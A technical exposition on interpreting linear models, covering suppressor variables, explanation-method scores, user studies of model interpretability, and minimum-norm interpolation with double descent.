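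The predictions of ridge regression with a fixed λ and of nearest-neighbour averages are linear in the outcomes, like those of OLS, but the predictions of trained networks generally are not. Even a linear model has no unique coefficients when it has more features than observations. *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* (2023) proves a weaker Gauss-Markov theorem for that case, which requires only the predictions at the training points to be unbiased. In some flexible models, such as partly linear models, one effect may still have a single true value, and an analyst can then compute a confidence interval for that effect alone.

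## A two-variable model whose coefficients mislead

Even when a linear model is exactly right and OLS recovers its coefficients without error, a reader may draw false conclusions from them. Two features are enough to show this. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal s mixed with noise d, while a second sensor, placed away from the source, picks up only the noise. The features are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and the outcome is the signal itself, y = s. Signal and noise are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Subtracting the second sensor's value from the first recovers the signal:

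y = x₁ − x₂.

The second sensor gets a coefficient of −1, as large as that of the first, although its value is unrelated to the outcome. If s and d can each only be 1 or −1, there are four equally likely cases:

| s | d | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The value of x₂ alone gives no information about y, because each value of x₂ occurs once with y = 1 and once with y = −1. The value of x₁ determines y when x₁ is 2 or −2, but when x₁ is 0, x₂ is also needed. For example, if the total x₁ is 0 and the noise x₂ is 1, the signal y must be −1.

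### The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem

A feature's coefficient in a regression with several features equals the slope from regressing the outcome on only the part of that feature that the others cannot predict. Econometricians call this the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, although statisticians have known it since Udny Yule's work of 1907, according to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020). It follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data arose.

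The proof is short. All variables here have mean zero, so the model needs no constant. Write the OLS fit as y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + e, and regress x₁ on x₂ to get x₁ = cx₂ + r. The residual r is orthogonal to x₂, and e is orthogonal to both features and therefore to r. Multiplying the first equation by r and summing over the observations gives

Σry = b₁Σrx₁ + b₂Σrx₂ + Σre = b₁Σr²,

and so b₁ = Σry / Σr², which is the slope from regressing y on r.

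For the first sensor, regressing x₁ on x₂ gives a slope of 1 and leaves x₁ − x₂ = s. Regressing y on s gives a coefficient of 1. For the second sensor, regressing x₂ on x₁ gives a slope of 0.5, because their covariance is 1 and the variance of x₁ is 2. This leaves

x₂ − 0.5x₁ = (d − s)/2.

Subtracting half of x₁ from x₂ leaves a remainder that contains the signal with a minus sign, although x₂ itself contained no signal. The remainder has a covariance of −0.5 with y and a variance of 0.5, so its coefficient is −1. The coefficient of x₂ therefore describes how y relates to a mixture of both sensors, not to the second sensor alone.

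*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the analyst has to remove the other features' contribution from the feature of interest but can leave the outcome as it is. Removing it from the outcome as well makes the residuals and the robust standard error match those of the full regression. The usual standard error still needs a correction, because the one-feature regression counts too few coefficients in the divisor n − p.

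### Omitted-variable bias

Without the second sensor, the coefficient of x₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, the covariance of x₁ and y divided by the variance of x₁. In general, the coefficient in the shorter model is

b₁ + b₂ × (slope of x₂ on x₁),

which here is 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second term is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the omitted feature has a coefficient of zero or is uncorrelated with the one that remains.

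Whether 0.5 is wrong depends on what the analyst wants to use it for. It is the best coefficient for predicting from the first sensor alone, with an expected squared error of 0.5. Using the "unbiased" coefficient of 1 without x₂ would raise the error to 1, no better than always predicting zero. But as an estimate of the coefficient in the full model, 0.5 is half the true value, and collecting more data does not correct it.

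Dropping x₁ instead changes the coefficient of x₂ from −1 to −1 + 1 × 1 = 0, so the omitted-variable bias cancels the misleading coefficient. Including every relevant variable therefore improves the predictions here but makes the coefficients harder to interpret.

### Variance inflation

Correlation between features also makes coefficients less precise. Suppose the outcome contains an additional random error with variance σ². By the theorem, the coefficient of x₁ is Σry / Σr², so its variance is σ²/Σr². If ρ is the correlation between the features, regressing x₁ on x₂ leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variation in x₁, and the variance of the coefficient is

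σ² / Σx₁² × 1/(1 − ρ²).

The last factor is the variance inflation factor. In the sensor example ρ² is 0.5, so both coefficients have twice the variance they would have with uncorrelated features. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance by 5.3, and one of 0.99 by 50. With more than two features, ρ² becomes the share of one feature's variance that the others together can predict.

Correlation between the features does not harm the predictions in the same way. The variances of the predictions at the training points add up to σ²p, however strong the correlation is. Errors in the two coefficients largely offset each other as long as the features have the same correlation in new data.

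An analyst may therefore prefer to drop a feature and accept the bias. With one observation of each of the four cases, the coefficient of x₁ has an expected squared error of σ²/4 in the full model and 0.25 + σ²/8 in the shorter one, so the shorter model estimates it more accurately if σ² is above 2. With a hundred observations of each case, σ² would have to be above 200.

Variance inflation is thus a problem of too little data, but even an infinite sample would produce the coefficient of −1. An analyst who only checks whether the coefficient comes out about the same on fresh data will therefore find no problem with it.

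### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026) note in *cc-Shapley* that some published definitions of the term contradict each other. Their own definition is causal, and they illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test.

In the simulation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes. Diabetes raises measured blood glucose by 40 units, and each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4. Carbohydrate intake and diabetes are independent. Yet a linear regression that predicts diabetes from glucose and carbohydrate would give carbohydrate a coefficient of −0.0067, so 30 more grams at the same glucose level would lower the predicted probability of diabetes by 20 percentage points. The coefficient is negative because a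 larger breakfast accounts for more of the measured glucose and leaves less to be explained by diabetes, not because carbohydrate prevents the disease.

Glucose is a collider here, a common effect of two causes. Among people with the same value of a collider, its causes generally become associated even if they are independent in the population. In the sensor example, the collider is x₁, and signal and noise always have opposite signs among the cases with x₁ = 0.

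### The statistical association property

Wilming, Budding and colleagues write in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023) that such examples "refute the widely accepted notion" that linear models are easy to interpret. They describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex and so gives sex a nonzero weight. A clinician who sees the weight may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

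In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) turn this objection into a formal requirement. A feature attribution method, which scores each feature by its importance, has the *statistical association property* if it gives nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. The requirement is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that scored every feature as zero would meet it.

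They argue that people need this property for nearly everything they want from explanations. Without it, an expert may reject a sound model because it gives weight to a feature known to be unrelated to the disease, and a scientist may follow up a feature unconnected with the outcome. Audits for discrimination are perhaps the most troubling case, because a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove its influence from another feature. In the sensor example, the full model predicts s, which is independent of x₂. If an auditor objected to the weight on x₂ and had the model refitted without it, the new predictions, 0.5x₁, would be correlated with x₂, which is the dependence the auditor wanted to prevent.

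### How explanation methods score a suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common explanation methods give in a similar two-feature problem, where the outcome is a class and the noise in the two features is correlated. The same methods are easy to apply to the model x₁ − x₂. Some of them explain a single prediction, and for those the table uses x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, where the model predicts −1.

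| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or gradient; LIME, which fits a linear model around one case | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from zero | 0 | −1 |
| SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over all orders of adding features, if it treats them as independent | 0 | −1 |
| SHAP, if it takes their correlation into account | −0.5 | −0.5 |
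| Counterfactual: smallest change that brings the prediction to zero | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Permutation importance: rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance of the feature with the prediction | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM: how much the average prediction varies with the feature | 0.71 | 0 |

Only the last two methods give the suppressor a score of zero. Integrated gradients and the simpler version of SHAP attribute this entire prediction to the suppressor, which is unrelated to the outcome. Keeping only the highest-scoring features would not solve the problem, because the suppressor can have the larger weight. If the second sensor recorded the noise at half strength, its weight would be −2, twice the size of the first sensor's.

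A common way to check an explanation is to remove the features it ranks highly and see whether the model's accuracy drops. Haufe and colleagues point out that suppressors like x₂ pass this check because removing them makes the predictions worse, so the check cannot reveal that the explanation is misleading.

The benchmark by Wilming and colleagues applies explanation methods to linear classifiers of 64-pixel images. One corner of each image contains only signal, another contains only noise that also affects a third corner, and a good method should highlight only pixels that contain signal. Wilming and colleagues measured how well each method's scores separate these pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance reached only about 0.6 even when the classifier was nearly perfect, while methods that use the covariance of the features came close to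 1. But the benchmark defines an important pixel as one associated with the class, which is what the covariance-based methods measure, so they were almost certain to do well.

Neural networks for images seem to have a further problem, because attribution methods, which score the importance of each area of an image, mostly highlight what stands out visually. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a set of pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second and on none in the third. When the watermark stopped being informative, the score for separating the classes fell from 0.92 to 0.79 for networks trained on the first version, which shows that they had relied on it. But five attribution methods highlighted the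 watermark for all three groups of networks, including those trained without it. Whether the watermark was present in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The scores therefore reveal little about whether a network uses a feature as a clue, uses it to cancel noise or has learned nothing about it.

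### From weights to patterns

For linear models there is a simple repair, which Haufe and other colleagues proposed in 2014 for brain recordings. It multiplies the vector of weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the sensor example the variances are 2 and 1 and the covariance is 1, so the weights 1 and −1 become

2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for x₁

1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for x₂.

Each result is the covariance between a feature and the model's prediction, and together they form what Haufe calls the activation pattern. The weights extract the signal from the sensors, while the pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. The two are not interchangeable, because using the pattern's values, 1 and 0, as coefficients would predict y by x₁ alone, with an expected squared error of 1.

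With OLS, the repair multiplies the coefficients by the covariance matrix of the features, which by the normal equations gives the covariances between the features and the outcome. An analyst could compute these directly from the data without fitting a model. The transformation adds something only when the model's predictions differ from those of OLS, for instance because of a penalty on the coefficients. It then describes the signal that the model extracts.

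*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method first approximates the model around one case with a linear function, as LIME does. It then regresses each feature on the linear function's output, giving more weight to training examples near the case. The slopes of these regressions are the explanation.

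The illustration of PatternLocal has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the outcome is the sign of s₁s₂. The best model computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), whose gradient with respect to the suppressor x₃ is generally not zero. The derivation gives x₃ a PatternLocal score of exactly zero, but it uses the population covariances as if they also held near the case being explained. In a small, round neighbourhood, the features vary almost independently, so the method returns nearly the same weights it was meant to correct. It needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show the correlation but narrow enough for a linear function to fit the model.

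On artificial images with known important pixels, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved around. But when the shapes moved and neighbouring pixels had correlated noise, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which ignore the model.

On brain scans with artificial lesions, Gjølbye and colleagues mainly measured how far the importance scores lay from the true lesions, where lower is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.101, PatternLocal 0.166 and LIME 0.171. When the researchers counted only the areas with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best distance, 0.102, but 83 per cent of its importance still fell outside the lesions, compared with 54 per cent for integrated gradients, whose results varied widely between scans. These results do not support their conclusion that PatternLocal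 consistently outperforms existing methods. They also tuned its settings on images with known answers, which someone explaining a real model would not have.

The three-feature illustration also exposes a weakness in the statistical association property. The sign of s₁s₂ depends on both signals, so x₁ and x₂ are each independent of the outcome when taken alone. Read literally, the property would require a score of zero for every feature in a model that predicts perfectly. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their example, the product of two independent features with values 0 and 1, does not quite work because each feature alone helps to predict the product, but it does work with values of −1 and 1.

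### What a coefficient can be taken to mean

The coefficient of −1 correctly describes the model, but it is a mistake to read it as a description of the sensor and the signal. By Räz's distinction, the model remains easy to understand. The examples do show that the way many people use coefficients to understand the world is mistaken, which may well be what the critics have in mind.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right attribution depends on the purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model made a prediction about them need scores that reflect how the model uses its inputs, while scientists looking for the genes behind a disease need scores that reflect relationships in the data, which means sharing credit among correlated features. In its gene-expression experiment, a version of SHAP that respects correlations found more of the true features when the model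 used only a few. But that version still gives the suppressor credit, as the table of scores shows.

Wilming and colleagues concede that knowing a feature's influence on the model can be useful for debugging. But they argue that correlated features do not change independently in practice, so changing one while holding the other fixed tells us little about how the model behaves in normal use. This holds for the sensors, where a one-unit rise in the noise raises both x₁ and x₂ and leaves the prediction unchanged.

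The disagreement becomes easier to settle once each question has its own number:

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the prediction change if only this input rises by one? | 1 | −1 |
| How much does the expected squared error rise if the analyst drops the feature and refits? | 1 | 0.5 |
| What is the feature's covariance with the outcome? | 1 | 0 |
| How much would the outcome change if someone raised the sensor's value by one? | 0 | 0 |

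The second row is the predictive question and the third is the associational one. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) shows that neither answer implies the other. A suppressor helps prediction without being associated with the outcome. Conversely, if a third sensor recorded a noisy copy of x₁, its values would be correlated with y, but its coefficient would be zero because it adds no information about y beyond what x₁ provides.

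Comparing the two answers can be informative. Weichwald and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Activity in some higher brain areas differed between the instructions but did not help to identify the instruction once the other recordings were known. They concluded that the instruction affects those areas only indirectly, through other brain processes. This assumes that no two influences cancel exactly.

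We can't answer the causal question in the last row from the data alone. Let x₁ be a firm's revenue, x₂ its costs and y its profit, each measured from its average. Suppose larger firms have costs and revenue that are higher by the same amount, so profit is unrelated to costs. The data can be identical to the sensor data, and OLS again gives coefficients of 1 and −1. This time the coefficients are causally correct, because spending one more unit of money without changing revenue lowers profit by one unit. The activation pattern would give costs a score of zero.

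Wilming and colleagues consider such exact cancellation, which is surely rare, irrelevant in practice. But partial cancellation is not rare. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the drug may appear almost unrelated to recovery even though it works.

Martin and Haufe address the causal question by adding causal knowledge to the calculation. In the breakfast example, they replace the observed glucose level with one set from outside, which breaks its link to both breakfast and diabetes. Carbohydrate then gets a score of zero, but only because they know which variables affect which. Experimenters can sometimes do without this knowledge. In a study like that of Weichwald and colleagues, they can assign the instruction at random, so any difference in brain activity between the instructions must be an effect of the instructions.

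## An experiment with people reading a linear price model

Whether a linear model is easy to understand depends partly on its readers. If it is easy to understand, people who see its coefficients should be able to work out what it will predict, and perhaps also notice when a prediction is badly wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression.

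### Two models with the same predictions

The smaller of the two models used only two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The larger model added the number of bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and a school. To keep the models alike, the researchers fixed the constant and the coefficients for bathrooms and floor area at their values in the small model and fitted only the other six. The larger model is therefore not a full OLS fit, and its residuals need not be orthogonal to the number of bathrooms or the floor area. Both models explain 82 per cent of the variance in prices. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose typical apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed.

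The experiment randomly assigned each participant to a two-feature or an eight-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. All participants saw the same predictions and all eight features of every apartment, so any difference between the groups must come from how the model was presented.

Participants first practised on ten apartments, for which they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price and then learned the actual price. They went on to twelve new apartments. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. This produced three measures:

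- Simulation error is the distance between a participant's guess of the model's prediction and the prediction itself. Predicting a model's output in this way is called forward simulation, and it tests directly whether a model is simulatable in Lipton's sense.
- Deviation is the distance between the participant's own estimate and the model's prediction. A small deviation on typical apartments means that the participant relied on the model.
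- Error correction is the same distance for two unusual apartments that the model overpriced, where a large deviation is better.

One of the unusual apartments had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the small model predicted $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The small model predicts $1.516 million for it, of which $1.05 million is for the bathrooms. These mistakes follow from the structural properties that make the model easy to read, because each bathroom adds $350,000 regardless of the apartment's size or number of bedrooms.

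### Simulation, reliance and error correction

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. The first three columns of results are averages over the ten typical apartments.

| What participants saw | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in own estimate | Estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
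| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

As expected, participants simulated the small visible model best, but they simulated the large one worst, so seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them. Even with two coefficients, many people evidently did not do the arithmetic. Rounding would have put anyone who applied the formula exactly off the displayed prediction by at most $50,000, but the average miss was $132,000.

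The researchers had also expected people to follow the small visible model more closely than the large hidden one. Participants instead followed the hidden model more closely, by $4,000, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.5). These figures imply a standard error of about $6,000, so a true advantage of more than $10,000 for the visible model is unlikely, and $10,000 is less than 1 per cent of the average price. Participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions.

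The result for large mistakes was the most surprising. The prediction shown for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.5 million, and participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to it than those who did not (p = 0.003). The evidence from the two-bathroom apartment is less clear, because seeing the coefficients made estimates of its price less accurate but did not significantly change how far they were from the model's prediction. Both results can be true only if many estimates fell outside the range between the actual price and the prediction.

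Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided all prices by ten, to check whether New York's high prices had confused people. The simulation error was $12,000 for the small model with visible coefficients and $20,000 to $26,000 for the others. Deviation was $14,000 in three groups and $16,000 in the group that saw eight coefficients. Estimates for the three-bathroom apartment averaged $146,000 and $136,000 with visible coefficients, and $132,000 and $122,000 with hidden ones.

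### Weight of advice

Deviation is an imperfect measure of reliance because a participant may have had the model's price in mind already. The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, therefore used the weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where m is the model's prediction and u₁ and u₂ are the participant's estimates before and after seeing it. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $900,000 when the prediction is $1 million has a weight of 0.5. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model.

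The average weight was 0.64 for both visible models, 0.55 for the small hidden model and 0.60 for the large hidden one. A fifth group saw the same predictions labeled "Human Expert", and its average weight was 0.61. The preregistered comparison was between the small visible model and the large hidden one, and the difference was again not significant.

That comparison changes both the number of features and their visibility. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separate the two in an appendix to an earlier version of the paper and find a higher weight of advice when the coefficients are visible (p = 0.001). But in the same analysis of the first experiment, visible coefficients made people deviate more from the model (p = 0.016). Visibility therefore seems to have had small and inconsistent effects on reliance, rather than no effect.

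The third experiment also failed to reproduce the harmful effect on error correction. Participants corrected the model's prices for the overpriced apartments about equally well whether or not they saw the coefficients.

### Did the coefficients distract people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer a two-part explanation. The first part is that visible coefficients put more numbers on the screen, which may make people overlook an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants in the third experiment were more likely to have noticed it because they had already studied each apartment without the model. The second part is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their estimates with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model well had guessed a number that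 was too high for the apartment. Those who could not see the coefficients often wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they had guessed lower.

The fourth experiment had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model, and left out the guessing step. Half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, which they should take into account. A second invented apartment had three bathrooms in just 350 square feet.

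| Average estimate | Visible, no warning | Hidden, no warning | Visible, warning | Hidden, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| Three bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, visible coefficients again led to higher estimates. For the larger apartment, the gap was $110,000, close to the $120,000 gap between the two-feature groups in the first experiment. Anchoring on one's own guess therefore cannot be the main cause. With the warning, the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

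This fits the overload explanation but does not establish it. The warning told people what was wrong and what to do about it, so it would help no matter why they had missed the problem. Perhaps the coefficients made the high price look justified, since people could see that it came from three bathrooms at $350,000 each. The two explanations lead to different expectations for the eight-feature model. If too much detail is the problem, eight visible coefficients should do more harm than two, but in the first two experiments people who saw eight gave lower, and therefore better, estimates for the three-bathroom apartment. Anchoring might account for that, but the fourth experiment, which removed the guess, did not include the eight-feature model, so it could not test this. The researchers also did not track where people looked.

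The evidence that detail hurts is stronger for typical apartments. People who saw eight coefficients were worst at simulating the model, followed it least and made the largest errors in their own price estimates. In the first experiment, though, those errors were at most $16,000 larger than the other groups'. One of the eight coefficients, for total rooms, was negative because rooms are correlated with bedrooms and bathrooms. It may have looked like a mistake, like the suppressor's coefficient in the sensor example.

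The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, hiding the coefficients until someone requests them, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. The second model may be unnecessary for a linear regression, because the leverage formula already measures how far a case lies from the training data. Three bathrooms in 726 square feet is an unusual combination even for the two-feature model.

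### Weights compared with rules

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared coefficients with decision-tree rules as explanations. Their 340 participants predicted how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. The explanations were a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a class, and a decision tree. Both only imitated the network, and the researchers chose cases so that each matched the network's classification 90 per cent of the time.

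Participants also did counterfactual simulation, in which they had to change one feature so that the network's classification flipped. With a linear model, they can find the size of the change by dividing the total by the feature's weight, because that weight is constant. In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud. One wanted to bring a total of 290 below zero by changing a mushroom's height, which had a weight of 90, and worked out that the height had to fall by a little over three. Others avoided arithmetic and went by the sign of each weight and whether the feature looked high or low, or repeated an earlier change.

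| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, wine, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Forward simulation, mushrooms, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Counterfactual simulation, wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Neither format was better in every case. The rules worked well for mushrooms, where the relation between features and class is less linear and the tree was slightly smaller. People who had learned the rules did much worse when they could no longer see them, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer that weights are easier to remember. But participants saw the network's answer after every forward trial, and no group worked entirely without explanations, so some people may have learned from the answers and paid little attention to the weights.

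Human error explains only part of the low counterfactual scores. A participant could calculate the right change for the logistic regression and still fail to flip the network's prediction, because the network had a different boundary between the classes. The study also excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension test, so its results describe participants who already understood the display.

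### Correct explanations and understanding

The coefficients of a linear model describe it completely, whereas explanations of neural networks are usually approximations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked how much the accuracy of an explanation matters to users. In their preregistered study, 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would assign wavy curves to class A or class B. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or valley. Participants saw a heatmap marking the stretch, and the researchers varied its position so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the correct area.

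At 100, 85, 70 and 55 per cent correctness, participants predicted 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent of the classes correctly, where guessing would give 50. Their accuracy clearly fell when correctness dropped from 100 to 70 per cent, and a further reduction to 55 made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100 and 85 was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with no loss of accuracy and with a loss of almost 15 percentage points.

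Even a fully correct heatmap helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw one, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the classes correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern that determined the class. Some of the other 11 may have known it without being able to describe it. People also judged their own understanding poorly. With heatmaps that were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent of participants said they understood how the AI worked, although the participants as a group did little better than chance.

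A heatmap shows where to look but does not state the rule, so readers have to work out more for themselves than they would with a formula. Still, the apartment experiments suggest the same conclusion, because their participants had the exact formula and often did not use it.

### Lay readers and expert auditors

The participants in the apartment experiments were laypeople who spent at most an hour on the task and received a fixed payment of $1.00 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to multiply and add for every apartment. The experiments give good evidence about how such people react to one display, but professional auditors work differently. They can study a model's coefficients before any case comes up and look for places where they would lead to absurd predictions.

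Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this themselves when they designed the unusual apartments. They explain that the coefficients made it easy to see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. With a hidden model, they would have had to find the flaw by trial and error. Seeing the coefficients therefore helped the researchers find a mistake, even though it made the mistake harder for participants to catch.

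However, expertise doesn't guarantee that people will use interpretability tools correctly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted two such tools too much and misused them. A direct test would give experts models with planted flaws, show the coefficients to a random half of the experts, and count the flaws each group found over several days.

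## A regression with more features than observations

Even a linear model can lose several of its guarantees when it has more features than observations. Suppose a model with two coefficients and no constant is fit to a single observation with features x = (1, 2) and outcome y = 5. Any coefficients with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (1, 2), (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (3, 1). Statisticians call such an exact fit to all the training data interpolation.

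For a new case with features (1, 0), these four models predict 1, 5, 0 and 3. Each is additive and has one slope per feature, so the structural guarantees hold for all four. But someone reading the coefficients would conclude from one model that the first feature matters a great deal and from another that it doesn't matter at all, and the data can't show which conclusion is right. The four models agree only if the new case is a multiple of (1, 2).

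The usual way to choose is to take the minimum-norm solution, the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. The sums here are 5, 25, 6.25 and 10, and no other exact fit has a sum below 5, so the rule selects (1, 2). In general the solution is

b = X′(XX′)⁻¹y,

provided no observation's features are an exact linear combination of those of the others. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty λ shrinks to zero. In the example it gives (1, 2) × 5/(5 + λ).

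The minimum-norm solution is still a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the features, but its predictions depend on the units of measurement. If the analyst records the second feature in units one tenth the size, its value becomes 20 and the solution becomes (0.012, 0.249). The prediction for the new case (1, 0) drops from 1 to 0.012. In OLS with more observations than features, a change of units alters the coefficients but not the predictions.

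### Why gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, starts from some initial coefficients and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. For least squares, each step adds tX′(y − Xb) to the coefficients, where t is the step size. This is a weighted sum of the observed rows of features, with weights proportional to the current residuals. Starting from zero with t = 0.1, the coefficients in the example become (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). Each step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2).

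Hastie, Montanari and colleagues prove in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) that this happens for any data if the steps are small enough. The coefficients start at zero and each step adds a weighted sum of the rows, so they stay in the span of the rows. That span contains only one interpolating solution. Any other exact fit equals that solution plus a part perpendicular to every row, which changes no training prediction but makes the coefficient vector longer. For example, (5, 0) is (1, 2) plus (4, −2), and the sums of squares add up, since 25 = 5 + 20.

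The result depends on the starting point because gradient descent never changes the part of the coefficients perpendicular to the rows. From (4, 0), it ends at (4.2, 0.4), which also fits exactly.

### Why the error peaks and falls again

As an analyst adds features, the error on new cases may rise steeply until p reaches n and then fall again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2018, after seeing it in neural networks and other methods.

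An example with one observation shows the cause. Suppose its only feature has the value 0.1 and its outcome contains a random error of 1. To absorb the error, the coefficient has to move by 10. Now add a second feature with the value 2. The smallest change to the two coefficients that absorbs the same error is (0.025, 0.499), about a twentieth as long. At p = n, the model has just enough coefficients to reproduce the noise and only one way to do so. With more features, it can spread the same noise over many small changes.

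Hastie and colleagues calculate the resulting error for features that are independent and have variance one, when n and p are both large. Let γ = p/n, let σ² be the noise variance and let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients. The expected squared error of a prediction, beyond the noise in the new outcome itself, approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

The table applies these formulas with r² = 5 and σ² = 1. A rule that always predicts zero would have an error of 5.

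| Features per observation | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10.00 | 10.45 |
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1.25 | 3.47 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

As p grows beyond n, the variance falls but the fit becomes biased. The n rows span only n of the p dimensions, so on average the fit captures a fraction n/p of the true coefficients' squared length. With ten features per observation, it misses 90 per cent and does little better than predicting zero.

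In this setting, the error in the second descent never falls below that of a model with few features. Ridge regression with the best penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio, and its error never exceeds 5, because a very large penalty amounts to predicting zero. The peak therefore comes from fitting without a penalty. Hastie and colleagues show that choosing the penalty by leave-one-out error is almost optimal in large samples.

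More features can help if each one adds new information. In another calculation, the analyst observes only some of the relevant features, and the unobserved share of the signal shrinks as p grows. If that share is 1/(1 + γ), with r² and σ² as before, every model with fewer features than observations does worse than predicting zero. The lowest error, 4.6, comes at about five features per observation and is only slightly better than the error from predicting zero.

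Adding features helps most when a few hidden variables determine the outcome and every feature is a noisy measurement of them, because each new feature helps average out the measurement noise. The error keeps falling as p grows beyond n, and with very many features the best ridge penalty is close to zero.

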